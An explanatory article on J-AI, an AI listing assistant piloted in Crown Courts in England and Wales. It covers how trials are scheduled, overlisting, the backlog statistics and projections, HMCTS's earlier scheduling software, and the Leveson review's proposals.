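# J-AI, the AI listing assistant for the courts of England and Wales

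## How criminal courts schedule hearings, and what Lammy announced

On 24 February 2026, David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, announced at the Microsoft AI Tour in London that the criminal courts of England and Wales would pilot an artificial intelligence tool called J-AI. The tool is meant to help with listing, which is deciding when and where a court hears a case, which judge takes it and how much time it gets. Almost 80,000 cases were then waiting in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases, usually with a jury. Lammy's *We are calling time on the justice system of the past* presented J-AI as an assistant that would draw on the data available to judges and help them fit more cases into the time the courts have. He promised that a national rollout would begin "as soon as possible" if the pilot succeeded.

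Lammy spoke of the pilot in the future tense, but it was already under way at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts, according to the government's written statement to MPs on the same day, UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026). HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the government agency that runs the courts, was to carry out the pilot, according to the Ministry of Justice's press release, *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system* (2026).

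J-AI was one measure in the government's first response to the second part of Sir Brian Leveson's Independent Review of the Criminal Courts, which had come out earlier that month. The response also included a National Listing Framework, which the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary of England and Wales, would publish. National directions on listing already existed, but practice still differed from court to court, and the framework was meant to make it consistent. The government would also lift the cap on the Crown Court's sitting days for the coming year. A sitting day is one day on which one judge hears cases in one courtroom.

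Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, called AI listing "game changing", according to Simon's *‘Game changing’ AI listing to help clear court backlog* (2026). Richard Atkinson, a former president of the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, warned that AI was not "a silver bullet", as New Law Journal's *Fast lanes, J-AI & strategic listing to speed up justice* (2026) reported. The government had also used the phrase "a silver bullet" in its written statement, where it conceded that efficiency measures alone would not end the crisis.

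### How a case reaches the Crown Court

Nearly every criminal case starts in a magistrates' court, where three lay magistrates or one district judge sit without a jury. Summary offences, such as minor assaults and most motoring offences, stay there. The most serious offences, such as murder and rape, go straight to the Crown Court. Offences in between, such as theft and dangerous driving, are called "triable either way". The Ministry of Justice's *A Guide to Criminal court statistics* (2025) explains that these cases go to the Crown Court if the magistrates think them too serious for their own court or if the defendant asks for a jury. Magistrates also send some defendants to the Crown Court only for sentencing, and the Crown Court hears appeals from magistrates' decisions, so trials share judges and courtrooms with a lot of other work.

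The Crown Court is legally a single court, but Sackman (2026) told Parliament in *Crown Court* that it is spread over 84 buildings with more than 500 courtrooms. It sat for a total of 9,019 days in April 2026. Each centre keeps its own list.

### One case, from first hearing to trial date

In a hypothetical case, the police charge a man with dangerous driving, and the magistrates send him to the Crown Court. He is on bail. Two passers-by saw the crash, and one speaks little English.

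His first proper appearance there is the plea and trial preparation hearing. If he pleaded guilty, the judge could sentence him without a jury trial, but he pleads not guilty. So that the court can plan a trial, the lawyers on both sides must now tell the judge who will give evidence, what help those people need and how long the trial will take. The judge then places the case in a priority tier under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026), in force since 1 October 2026. The tier depends on how much delay would harm the people involved and the fairness of the trial. The judge also considers whether to reserve the case for a particular trial judge.

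The trial next gets either a Fixed Date or a Flexible Date. A Fixed Date is a specific day on which the court is highly confident of having a judge and a courtroom free. With a Flexible Date, the court reasonably expects to fit the trial in, either within a day or two of a named date or at some point in a period of up to a week. Flexible Dates allow the court to put more than one trial in the same slot. Courts deliberately list more trials than the courtrooms can take, which is known as overlisting. Some cases end at the last minute, with a guilty plea or a prosecution that collapses, and Leveson explains in *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts Overview* that the spare cases keep the courtroom busy when that happens. He also notes that overlisting means some trials cannot go ahead.

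If the judge decides that the driver should have a Fixed Date, the listing officer, the court employee who runs the schedule day to day, has to find one. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for Listing Officers and HMCTS Staff* (2026) sets out what the officer has to bring together, most of which can go wrong independently of the rest.

The courtroom must have whatever the trial needs, such as a secure dock, a video link or step-free access. The judge must be free and, for some offences, must hold a specific authorisation, though most Crown Court judges can try an ordinary offence like dangerous driving. The witnesses must be available, and the interpreter must attend on the day the second passer-by gives evidence. A more vulnerable witness might need an intermediary, a specialist who helps a person understand and answer questions. The defendant is on bail, which makes scheduling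 easier. If he were in prison, the officer would also have to take account of the custody time limit, the legal limit on how long the state can hold someone awaiting trial.

Advocates also have trials in other towns, and the dates can clash. Some judges treat a clash as a matter of the advocate's convenience, which barristers resent. The Criminal Bar Association, their professional body, argued in *Consultation Criminal Courts Listing CBA Response* (2026) that the cause is almost always an equally important case before another judge at another court. The listing officer can see the clash but has no control over the other court's diary. The new rules make the advocate's availability a secondary factor. If another suitable advocate can reasonably take over without unfairness, the first one's absence will not normally justify moving a trial.

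Everything above depends on the time estimate. If the lawyers say three days, the officer looks for three consecutive days when the judge, the room and the people are all available. The parties provide the estimate and must keep it up to date, and since October it must include time for the jury to deliberate. Courts have not always counted in the same way. Greater Manchester Crown Courts (2026) told practitioners that estimates there ran from the swearing-in of the jury until it retired to consider its verdict. A trial estimated at three days in Manchester could therefore occupy a courtroom for longer than one with the same estimate at a centre that counted through to the verdict. Anyone comparing estimates across centres, with or without software, would need to know which convention each court had used.

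A date in the diary is still some way from a trial. The court goes back over the match several times as the week approaches:

- Four weeks before the trial week, it publishes an Advance List of the trials it expects to hear.
- During the third week before, court staff hold a Case Progression Meeting with the Crown Prosecution Service and the Witness Care Unit, which looks after witnesses. They check whether each case is ready and whether it is likely to go ahead. In the driver's case, this is a good moment to discover that nobody has booked the interpreter, or that a new expert witness has turned three days into five.
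- Two weeks before, the court publishes a Firm List. Staff should have settled any serious problem by then, as far as they can.
- On the day before, the Daily List appears, in draft by noon and in final form by 15:30 if possible. It shows whether the trial has to stay in one courtroom or may move to another.

A Fixed Date does not tie the trial to a particular courtroom, so the court may not assign one until the afternoon before the trial starts.

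### Who is responsible for the list

Listing is "a judicial responsibility and function". The *Criminal Practice Directions 2015 Division XIII Listing* (2015) opened with that phrase. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2023), which governed listing when Lammy spoke, used it as a heading, and the 2026 rules also include it. The principle comes from the Concordat, a January 2004 agreement between the Lord Chief Justice and the Lord Chancellor. Under that agreement, judges, working with court staff, are responsible for assigning cases to courts and listing them before particular judges. According to the current rules, judges have this responsibility because the timing and priority of a case directly affect whether the proceedings are fair.

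The Resident Judge, the senior judge at each Crown Court centre, is responsible for listing there. Presiding Judges rank above Resident Judges and manage listing across a region, or "circuit". The Senior Presiding Judge ranks above them and acts for the Lady Chief Justice.

Listing officers work for HMCTS but run the list under the Resident Judge's direction. They may tell a judge which dates, rooms and judges are available. They may not pick a priority tier when the record lacks one, move an existing trial to make way for a more urgent one, or fit a trial into a gap in the diary by shortening an estimate that a judge has confirmed. If the court does not reach a trial because it has run out of time, the officer cannot choose another day, because the case has to go back before a judge. Officers can change a trial date themselves if both sides agree, the Resident Judge allows such changes for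 that type of case, and the change causes no undue delay. They can also arrange some transfers to other centres.

Listing officers formally decide little, but the same guidance asks them to give judges "realistic options", and assembling those options gives them a fair amount of influence over the choice. A tool like J-AI would be used at this stage, though the official descriptions differ slightly on who would use it. Lammy called it an assistant "for judges", while the UK Parliament statement describes tools that give listing officers fuller information about how long cases are likely to take.

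Lammy acknowledged in the speech that responsibility for listing "rightly" belongs to the judiciary and said that the government's duty is to provide support. The support announced that day included £2.78 billion for courts and tribunals over the coming year, the uncapped sitting days and J-AI. The Law Society Gazette reported that the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, welcomed the sitting days and expected better data and AI to "help listing officers and judges reduce the backlogs". Simon noted that she also reminded colleagues that listing decisions "will remain a judicial function".

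### Spreadsheets, or pen and paper

Lammy told his audience that J-AI would help move the courts away from local listing "done on basic spreadsheets". The written statement and the press release instead described the starting point as "pen and paper". Both descriptions are partly true but incomplete.

HMCTS's March 2025 case study, *Scheduling and listing*, describes how courts of all kinds worked before the agency brought in newer software. They often relied on unconnected paper diaries, basic calendars and spreadsheets. Staff lost time to administration, courtrooms were underused, and nobody had reliable figures on how courts used their rooms, staff and judges. Of these problems, the lack of reliable figures matters most for a tool that is supposed to learn from past cases.

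By then, though, the criminal courts also had Common Platform, a digital case management system they had all been using since September 2023. HMCTS reported that staff already listed most criminal hearings on it, using what it called basic scheduling functions. HMCTS was adding a better scheduling tool for the magistrates' courts, but mentioned only a "potential expansion" for the Crown Court. Staff still seem to have relied mostly on local diaries and spreadsheets for the harder task of working out which combination of room, judge and people would allow a trial to go ahead on a given day.

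Some of these separate systems were still in use after the speech. In September 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary was instructing staff to keep the formal case record, the court diary, "local planning tools" and the published lists consistent with one another, which would hardly be necessary if each court had a single shared schedule.

### Effective, cracked and ineffective trials

When the day of the trial arrives, official statistics sort what happens into three outcomes. The driver's case can illustrate each of them.

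A trial is effective if it starts on the day the court listed it for. In the Crown Court, the test is whether a jury has been sworn in. If twelve jurors take the oath on Monday morning and the prosecutor begins, the driver's trial is effective, even if the jury later fails to reach a verdict.

A trial cracks when the case ends before the trial starts, so the court doesn't need to set a new date. This happens if the defendant pleads guilty, as a driver might after seeing both witnesses waiting outside the courtroom, or if the prosecution offers no evidence.

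An ineffective trial does not start on the scheduled day and needs a new date. For example, if the interpreter fails to arrive, the second passer-by cannot give evidence and the judge has to postpone the trial. The prosecution, the defence or the court may be at fault. A trial is also ineffective if the court has no judge or room available for it.

If the court takes the trial out of the list before the day comes, statisticians count it separately, as a vacated trial.

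In April to June 2026, 31% of Crown Court trials cracked and 25% were ineffective, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026). The other 44% or so started on schedule. Both cracked and ineffective trials waste the preparation and perhaps the courtroom, but a cracked trial closes the case, while an ineffective one sends it back into the queue.

The effective category records only whether a trial began, so it hides overruns. Suppose the driver's three-day trial starts on time on Monday but runs until Friday. It still counts as effective. If the court had scheduled another trial for Thursday with the same judge and room, and has no others free, that second trial will count as ineffective, although everyone in it was ready.

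## How scheduling failures add to the backlog

The trial that lost its courtroom on Thursday stays in the backlog, which is all the cases the Crown Court has received but not yet completed. Over any period, the backlog grows by the number of cases the court receives minus the number it completes. Listing has almost no effect on how many cases arrive, since police, prosecutors and magistrates largely determine that, but it can raise or lower the number completed.

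The Crown Court received 397 more cases than it completed between April and June 2026 (28,234 compared with 27,837), according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). It had 80,829 open cases on 30 June. The ministry published these figures on 24 September, and its next release is due on 10 December.

| Period | Received | Completed | Difference | Open at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
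| 2019 | 102,487 | 97,373 | 5,114 | 38,341 |
| 2020 | 95,549 | 76,572 | 18,977 | 57,378 |
| 2021 | 95,594 | 93,399 | 2,195 | 59,008 |
| 2022 | 94,798 | 90,124 | 4,674 | 63,142 |
| 2023 | 107,417 | 102,149 | 5,268 | 67,599 |
| 2024 | 121,659 | 114,237 | 7,422 | 74,472 |
| 2025 | 120,693 | 114,490 | 6,203 | 80,462 |
| April to June 2026 | 28,234 | 27,837 | 397 | 80,829 |

The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026), published in March, put the backlog at 38,108 in 2019 and 80,203 at the end of December 2025, the first time it had passed 80,000. The ministry counts the cases open on its system on the last day of each period, so the change in the backlog does not exactly match the difference between cases received and completed. The ministry also revises old figures.

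About 45% of the backlog's growth since 2019 happened in 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced the number of cases the court could complete. But the backlog had begun to grow the year before and kept growing after the worst of the disruption was over. By 2025 the court was completing 18% more cases than in 2019, but it was also receiving 18% more. It had handled similar numbers before, completing 120,135 cases in 2016, more than in any full year since, though the average case is now more demanding.

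The backlog has recently almost stopped growing. It fell in the first quarter of 2026, its first quarterly fall since 2023, according to the Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026). By the end of June it was back above its December level, but by fewer than 400 cases. It seems to have stayed fairly stable in the second quarter because fewer cases came in. The courts received 6% fewer cases than in an average quarter of 2025 and completed about 3% fewer.

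The age of the cases in the backlog is a better sign of trouble than their number, because the backlog always includes cases that have just arrived. At the end of 2025 the median open case was 188 days old, up from 90 in 2019, and 21,002 cases had been open for a year or more. By October 2026 almost a third of the backlog had been waiting that long, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). Defendants who plead not guilty and go before a jury wait especially long. For those whose cases ended in the last quarter of 2025, the median wait for the main hearing was 48.9 weeks, up from 27.1 weeks in late 2019. The worst-affected courts were already setting trial dates for 2030 when Leveson reported.

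### How a bad schedule loses court time

A sitting day takes up a judge and a courtroom however little happens in it. Domínguez, Tomlinson and Zaranko calculated in *Productivity in the Crown Court* (Institute for Fiscal Studies, 2025) that the Crown Court heard cases for an average of 3.9 hours per sitting day in 2019–20. The average fell to 2.9 hours in 2022–23 and was 3.3 hours in 2024–25. A 15% drop in five years is a lot of court time, even though judges aren't expected to spend the whole working day in hearings.

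Courts lose some time to gaps in the schedule. If a defendant pleads guilty on the morning of a three-day trial, the courtroom may stand empty for those three days unless the listing officer has another case ready. Overestimating a trial's length also leaves gaps. If the court sets aside four days and the trial finishes in two, nothing is planned for the other two. The UK government's *Criminal Court Reform*, a factsheet on the impact of its courts bill, includes time lost to scheduling problems in its account of how courts spend their days, but gives no figure.

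When a trial runs longer than estimated and takes the next trial's slot, the court still spends the day hearing a case.

An ineffective trial makes the backlog larger only if the court completes fewer cases as a result, because the case itself was already in the backlog. When a defendant fails to appear and the room sits empty, the court loses that hearing time. When two trials are ready for one room and the court turns one away, it loses very little time that day. The postponement does more harm to the people in that trial, and some of the effects reach the court later. A judge has to deal with the case again to set another date, the lawyers have to prepare twice, and a witness who took the day off work may not come back.

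A defendant who might plead guilty also has less reason to do it soon if the trial is two years away. Domínguez and colleagues found that the average number of hearings before a guilty plea rose from 1.9 in 2019 to 2.3 in 2024, and they suggest that the backlog may be part of the reason. Leveson thinks that some defendants delay in the hope that victims and witnesses will give up, and he says that victims are withdrawing. A later plea is more likely to come after the court has set aside a courtroom for the trial.

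The number of cases that collapse because of delay is harder to estimate. In the last quarter of 2025 prosecutors dropped the cases of 18% of defendants with a known plea, up from about 10% before the pandemic, but they drop cases for many reasons. The backlog figures can't be used to count these collapses, because a dropped case is recorded as completed. The backlog therefore falls even when a prosecution collapses because the victim tired of waiting and withdrew.

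### Why trials fail on the day

The Crown Court listed 7,766 trials in April to June 2026, and roughly 1,900 of them (25%) were ineffective. Between 2016 and 2019, about half of trials were effective and about 15% were ineffective. The ineffective rate peaked at 36% in 2022, when criminal defence barristers were on strike for much of the year, and has been about 25% since 2024.

Court staff record a reason for each ineffective trial. In the last quarter of 2025, overlisting was the most common, at 26%, followed by an absent defendant (11%) and an unready prosecution (10%). Domínguez and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown for 2019 and 2024. The table below combines some of their categories and adds a rough judgement of whether a better schedule could have helped.

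| Recorded reason | 2019 | 2024 | Could listing influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlisting, or another case overran | 947 | 1,881 | Yes |
| Advocate busy in another trial | 12 | 377 | Partly |
| Advocate failed to attend | 59 | 758 | Mostly not |
| Prosecution or defence not ready | 642 | 1,375 | Mostly not |
| Defendant absent, ill or unfit | 883 | 1,404 | No |
| Prisoner not delivered to court | 74 | 186 | No |
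| Other | 1,305 | 1,841 | Unclear |
| Total | 3,922 | 7,822 | |

Overlisting and overruns accounted for 24% of the failures in 2024. Adding clashes between trials brings the share that listing could plausibly influence to 29%. Nearly half of the failures had causes that scheduling couldn't remove, such as a barrister who didn't attend or a prisoner who wasn't brought to court on time. Prosecution advocates failed to attend 18 times across England and Wales in 2019 and 444 times in 2024. Domínguez and colleagues interpret this increase as a sign of staff shortages.

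The division between the two groups in the table is not strict. A listing officer cannot get the prosecution's evidence ready, but if the court learns three weeks ahead that the evidence won't be ready, it can give the slot to another trial. The first trial then counts as vacated instead of ineffective. Vacated trials reached a record 5,788 in the last quarter of 2025, 19% more than a year earlier. A third were vacated because the defendant changed their plea to guilty, and 14% because the court expected to run out of time.

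A court could lower its ineffective trial rate by vacating doubtful trials early, without hearing any more cases. The rate is therefore a slightly misleading measure of good listing. Judging whether the schedule had improved would also require knowing how the court used the freed time.

### An invented example of overlisting

Courts knowingly cause a quarter of their own ineffective trials. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each trial has a 50% chance of being ready to start on its day, independently of the others.

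If the court lists one trial for one courtroom, the room is idle 50% of the time. If it lists two, the room is idle only when both fall through, which happens 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). On 50% of days, exactly one trial is ready and the court hears it. On the remaining 25%, both are ready and the court has to turn one away.

Over 200 such days, listing one trial a day gives 100 starts and turns nobody away. Listing two gives 150 starts but turns away 50 trials that were ready. Listing three gives 175 starts but turns away 125, so the third trial adds only 25 starts while turning away another 75 trials. Each further trial listed per day fills fewer of the remaining empty days and sends more people home.

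Courtrooms can start more trials by sharing them. If two courtrooms each list two trials a day separately, then over 200 days they start 300 trials between them and turn away 100. If they pool the same four trials so that either room can take any of them, they start 325 and turn away 75. The improvement comes from days when both of one room's trials collapse and both of the other's are ready. Pooling requires courtrooms and judges that can take each other's cases, but no extra judges or better forecasts.

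The 50% is invented, though it is not far from the real figure. In the last quarter of 2025, 42% of trials started as planned, and overlisting accounted for about another 7% (26% of the 26% that were ineffective). So perhaps half of all trials were ready or might have been. The assumption of independence is less realistic. One late prison van can hold up several trials in the same building, and the 2022 strike stopped trials across the country at once. When trials fail together, overlisting works less well, because the court has too few trials on some days and too many on others. Real trials also last several days, so a trial that starts on Monday may affect which trials can be heard on Thursday.

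The example treats all trials as equally likely to fail. A court that could tell which trials were more likely to fail would choose better pairs, but it would still have to decide how many people it was willing to turn away to keep a courtroom busy. Courts seem to have shifted towards keeping courtrooms busy. Senior officials told MPs that they had "run the system much hotter", and Domínguez and colleagues quote this remark to explain why failures from overlisting and overruns doubled between 2019 and 2024.

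### Listing among the other causes

Listing is one of many causes of the backlog, and probably not the largest. In her foreword to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Response to the Independent Review of Criminal Courts* (2026), the Lady Chief Justice wrote that the pandemic had sharply increased the number of open cases, and pointed to several factors from before and after it. Leveson considers chronic underfunding throughout the system the most significant cause. He notes that the Ministry of Justice's day-to-day spending in 2025/26 was set to be 14% lower in real terms than in 2007/08, and that defence lawyers are leaving criminal work, some of them for better-paid fields. He also blames complexity, because juries now hear phone and computer evidence that barely existed a generation ago, and procedural protections that he considers valuable take time.

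Sexual and violent offences also grew from 33% of the backlog in 2019 to 46% in 2024. Sexual offence cases averaged 8.5 hours of hearings in late 2024, compared with 3.1 hours for all cases, and defendants in these cases are much less likely to plead guilty.

Domínguez and colleagues estimated how much each factor mattered. Between 2019 and 2024, sitting days rose by 29%, but completed cases rose by only 17%. The court completed 1.16 cases per sitting day in 2019–20 but only 0.90 in 2022–23. If it had kept up the earlier rate, it would have completed about 78,000 more cases from 2021 to 2024, enough in theory to clear the whole backlog. Harder cases explain about 26,000 of that shortfall. The rise in ineffective trials explains at most about 10,000, or 13%.

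They say "at most" because they assumed that every extra ineffective trial meant one fewer completed case, although some of those trials got a new date soon afterwards and finished within the same period. They conclude that ineffective trials are better seen as a symptom of a struggling system than as a cause of its low output. This makes sense at least for trials that fail because of overlisting, since the courtroom is busy with another case.

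### How much better listing could recover

The figure of 10,000 covers all ineffective trials, including those that failed because of the strike. Overlisting and overruns accounted for about a quarter of the increase in ineffective trials between 2019 and 2024. Applying that share to the 10,000 gives 2,500 cases over four years, or a little over 600 a year, in a court that completes more than 114,000 cases a year. This estimate is crude and probably too high, since the courtrooms were mostly in use.

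Any further gain from better listing would probably come from filling the gaps in the sitting day. Raising hearing time from 3.3 hours per sitting day back to 3.9 would give the Crown Court 18% more hearing time without extra judges or courtrooms, which is worth more than any increase in sitting days that the government has planned. But scheduling is only one reason for the lost hours. Late prisoners and missing barristers also leave judges waiting, and Domínguez and colleagues do not divide the lost time by cause. About 42,000 of their 78,000 missing completions remain unexplained after harder cases and ineffective trials are counted, and poor scheduling could account for a large or small part of those.

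The court may also have less slack left than these figures suggest. After adjusting for harder cases, Domínguez and colleagues found that its output per sitting day had returned to about its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2024, when the backlog was still rising.

In its modelling, the government assumes that efficiency measures will bring a gain of about 5% in 2028/29, levelling off at about 10% in 2030/31. If the 10% gain means 10% more work from each sitting day, it would be equivalent to roughly 11,700 extra sitting days a year. Better listing would account for only part of this, alongside case coordinators, video hearings, faster prisoner transport and the rest of the efficiency programme. The factsheet gives no separate figure for any measure.

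### Projections to 2035

In his February speech, Lammy projected that the backlog would reach about 200,000 cases by 2035 with no action, about 174,000 with investment, and about 87,000 with both investment and structural reform. The factsheet gives the figures behind these projections and two further scenarios that include efficiency.

| Scenario | March 2030 | March 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No additional investment | 134,000 | 205,000 |
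| Investment | 123,000 | 174,000 |
| Investment and efficiency | 111,000 | 133,000 |
| Investment and reform | 92,000 | 87,000 |
| Investment, reform and efficiency | 82,000 | 49,000 |

"Investment" here mostly means more sitting days. Lifting the cap on them from April 2026 adds fewer days than Lammy's word "unlimited" might suggest. In the model, the court sits for 111,250 days in 2025/26 and 117,000 by 2028/29. The increase is only about 5% because judges and lawyers are in limited supply and training more takes years.

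In the government's model, adding efficiency measures to investment lowers the projected 2035 backlog by 41,000 cases, but the backlog still grows by more than half from the 84,000 assumed for March 2026. Leveson also concluded in his review that efficiency measures by themselves would not keep up with incoming cases, let alone reduce the backlog. He wanted funding and structural reform as well.

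The two scenarios with reform no longer match government policy. They assumed that from March 2028 judges sitting without a jury would try many of the Crown Court cases likely to end in a sentence of three years or less. On 4 October 2026 Alex Norris, by then Justice Secretary, dropped that plan. He kept judge-only trials for long and technical fraud cases, the power for magistrates to impose longer sentences, and the change that stops defendants from insisting on a jury trial when magistrates are willing to hear the case.

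Most of the expected saving came from the parts of the package that were kept. The government had estimated that the whole package would reduce demand by 27,000 sitting days in 2028/29. Ending the defendant's choice of court accounted for 16,000 of those, the new sentencing powers for 8,000, and the judge-only division for less serious cases for 5,000, with overlaps and smaller items making up the difference. If the benefit by 2035 shrinks in proportion, the 87,000 becomes about 103,000, though an earlier start could recover some of the lost benefit. *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says* (Lithgow, 2026) reports Norris as saying that legislating for judge-only trials would have been "complicated to implement" and would have slowed down the whole package. He still expected the backlog to start falling during the current Parliament.

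The model's starting point already looks too high. It put the backlog at 84,000 open cases in March 2026, but the actual count three months later was under 81,000. In the scenarios without efficiency gains, the model's figure for March 2027 is 93,000. To reach that, the backlog would have to grow by about 12,000 in nine months, after growing by fewer than 400 in the previous six. The Criminal Bar Association argued in June that the new figures undermined the government's case for restricting jury trials. The government would presumably answer that its projections depend on demand over a decade, and that it expects newly recruited police officers to bring many more charges.

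## Earlier scheduling software and the Leveson review's proposals

HMCTS had been developing scheduling software for years before Lammy's speech. By early 2025 the civil and family courts and the tribunals had one system and the magistrates' courts were getting another, but the Crown Court had neither.

### ListAssist

HMCTS originally planned ListAssist as a single online tool for listing criminal, civil, family and tribunal hearings. In 2021 it said that more than 500 listing staff would use the tool, that the technology would cost £3.2 million, and that it would be rolled out across England and Wales in 2022. HMCTS hired McGirr Technologies, a supplier of case management software, to develop it, and began a pilot at Oxford County Court in January 2021. A listing officer there, who was working across several systems, hoped that ListAssist would gather the information in one place and schedule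 some of the simpler cases by itself.

By March 2025 ListAssist was running in every civil and family court and tribunal. HMCTS reported that it lists routine procedural hearings automatically and, for other hearings, shows listing officers what is available at several locations at once. It also collects data on how long hearings last. HMCTS credits its new scheduling tools with fewer errors and better use of courtrooms, but gives no figures for either.

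Routine hearings suit automation because they tend to be short and involve few people. Deciding how far to overlist trials is a different kind of problem, and HMCTS's description gives no indication that ListAssist handles it.

### The scheduling tool in Common Platform

At some point after 2021, HMCTS dropped its plan to extend ListAssist to the criminal courts. It chose instead to add scheduling functions to Common Platform, which staff already used, so that improvements would come "quicker and more smoothly".

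In June 2022 HMCTS promised, in *Bringing Common Platform to more criminal courts*, a purpose-built listing tool among the features due that summer and autumn. Courts in Mold, Kent, Essex and Redditch successfully tested a scheduling tool in autumn 2024. If this was the promised tool, it was about two years late. The first version went live in early 2025 in all magistrates' courts in Wales and the South East, and by March HMCTS was extending it to the other regions.

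The tool manages sessions, which are blocks of courtroom time, in the magistrates' courts. Staff can create, view and change sessions, and can plan beyond the old six-month limit. In March 2025 HMCTS was still working on a calendar that would show two weeks instead of one day, and on a display of free space that would save staff from checking other systems. Staff could see what time was available, but they still had to work out which cases to put there.

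A six-month limit would have been hopeless in the Crown Court, where some centres were setting trial dates years ahead.

### What the Crown Court used

The Judiciary of England and Wales (2019) described the criminal courts' main computer systems, Libra, Crest and Xhibit, as "creaking" after 30 years in place. Common Platform was supposed to replace them, but that work was still unfinished in 2024. The target for retiring Libra and Xhibit was then March 2025, according to UKAuthority's *HMCTS to retain and improve Digital Case System for Crown Courts*.

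The Crown Court also had the Digital Case System, which holds the papers in each case. HMCTS's *Completing reform Common Platform* (2024) confirmed that the agency had cancelled its plan to move that work to Common Platform. Court staff, judges and lawyers had told the agency that the existing system worked well. Crown Court listing officers therefore used both systems, as well as local diaries and spreadsheets.

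The Crown Court seems to have missed out on a proper scheduling tool mainly because HMCTS decided to build criminal scheduling into Common Platform, had to wait for that system, and then gave the tool to the magistrates' courts first.

HMCTS had also grown wary of disrupting the Crown Court. It dropped its plan to replace the Digital Case System "to protect operational performance of the criminal courts", according to Civil Service World's *HMCTS cancels part of controversial Common Platform rollout*. The backlog had just passed 64,000, and HMCTS's chief executive, Nick Goodwin, said cancelling would help keep the reform programme "deliverable". The decision concerned case papers, but the same worry would apply to any software that every listing officer had to learn while the backlog was at a record high.

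### Leveson's findings on Crown Court listing

Leveson's review covered AI from the start. PublicTechnology's *Review of courts system asked to consider AI* (2024) reported that in December 2024 the then Justice Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked him to consider how new technologies, including AI, could improve the criminal courts. Katie Atkinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool, was one of his five expert advisers and focused on digital change and the responsible use of AI, according to the university's *Sir Brian Leveson reflects on the Criminal Courts Review*.

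In Part II, published on 4 February 2026, Leveson found no consistent approach to listing across the country. A plain-language version, the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts' *The problems in criminal courts in England and Wales*, contrasts the magistrates' courts, which have a scheduling tool, with the Crown Court, where the method depends on the location. This variation makes it hard to treat people alike in different parts of the country. The document blames both the pressures behind the backlog and uncertainty about how many judges will be available. Software could help courts plan around that uncertainty, but it would not increase the number of judges.

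Barristers had told the judiciary about similar variation a month earlier. The Criminal Bar Association praised the working relationship between listing officers and barristers' clerks, but said that some centres were slow to reply. It also complained that local protocols on appearing by video were sometimes inconsistent. These protocols affect scheduling because a video link can save a hearing date that would otherwise be lost. A national tool that treated video as an option everywhere would suggest dates that some judges would refuse.

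Leveson called for better training for listing officers and a review of their grades. The plain-language version adds that somebody should check whether their pay is high enough. He also found that the criminal justice agencies relied on old IT systems that exchanged information poorly, and he recommended improving both the data and the connections between systems. To find out whether a prisoner or a prosecution file will be ready, a listing officer needs information that another organisation holds.

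### Recommendations 94 and 95

Part II contains 135 recommendations. According to the UK Parliament statement of 24 February, numbers 94 and 95 are about using new technology, particularly AI, to improve scheduling. Leveson's overview, which doesn't cite recommendation numbers, proposes giving judges AI tools to help with listing, giving courts dashboards of live data, and putting the scheduling tools within Common Platform.

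LexisNexis' *AI, Remote Hearings and Case Management* (2026) describes the proposal as a national scheduling tool, built into Common Platform, that would bring all listing data together. Leveson recommends types of technology and their capabilities but does not name products. The plain-language version describes an online system for recording court lists, collecting information and producing reports, and says that this "could be done using AI". Much of his proposal is therefore ordinary record-keeping on a national scale. This may be more valuable than the AI, since an AI tool can do little with trial data that courts have recorded in different ways or not at all.

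Putting the tools inside Common Platform suggests that HMCTS, which runs that system, should build them. The judiciary appears to agree. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (July 2026) answers only the recommendations that concern the Lady Chief Justice's responsibilities and does not address recommendations 94 and 95, but it says that judges are working with HMCTS "on its development of listing tools". The February statement to MPs left open whether J-AI would be part of Common Platform or a separate product.

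In recommendation 92, Leveson asked senior judges to write a national listing framework that was "readily capable of being turned into a digital listing tool". Under his plan, courts would first agree on terms, principles and priorities, and developers could then build software around them. The government instead started its pilots more than seven months before the framework took effect.

An estimate of how long a trial will last can be useful whatever the rules on priority. But a tool that suggested which of two trials should go first would depend on those rules, so one built before October might have needed substantial changes afterwards.

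Leveson also said AI should serve "solely to augment rather than replace human decision-making", as Szaniszlo reports in *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*. He approved of tools that help with productivity, insight and accessibility, but warned against "predictive" tools, which analyse data to forecast outcomes, because he thought the risk of bias was too great.

This is hard to reconcile with J-AI, since an estimate of how long a case will take is a forecast. Leveson may have been thinking mainly of predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where a biased answer could deprive someone of their liberty. A wrong estimate of a trial's length does less damage, but it could still be unfair if, for example, the tool regularly allowed too little time for trials with interpreters, so that those trials overran or were postponed more often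 than others.

### The ministry's AI plan

The Ministry of Justice had been considering AI for scheduling before the Leveson review finished. On 31 July 2025 it published its *AI action plan for justice*, which covers courts, tribunals, prisons and probation, and mentions reducing court backlogs as a possible benefit. The plan's three priorities are to improve governance, ethics and infrastructure for AI, to use AI where it could have a large effect, and to invest in staff and outside partners.

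The Ministry of Justice's Justice AI Unit has an undated page on the scheduling project, *AI Scheduling & Resource Management*, which puts the work in the "Scan" phase, meaning the unit was still exploring the idea. By the time Lammy spoke, two Crown Courts were piloting a tool, so the work had either moved on quickly or progressed separately from what the page describes.

The unit had in mind a more ambitious system than the one the government described to MPs. The software would use live data on staff, capacity, risks and priorities to work out the best schedule, and would revise it automatically after a cancellation or transfer. Its uses would include prisons and court listing. With a tool that only estimates how long trials will take, the listing officer still builds the schedule. Software that rebuilds the schedule automatically would come much closer to making decisions that judges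 are supposed to make, such as which trial takes priority when two need the same room.

The unit's main evidence came from the NHS, which it said had used AI successfully to schedule surgical teams. The unit named no hospital and gave no results on its page. Lammy also cited the NHS as a source of ideas in his statement to MPs.

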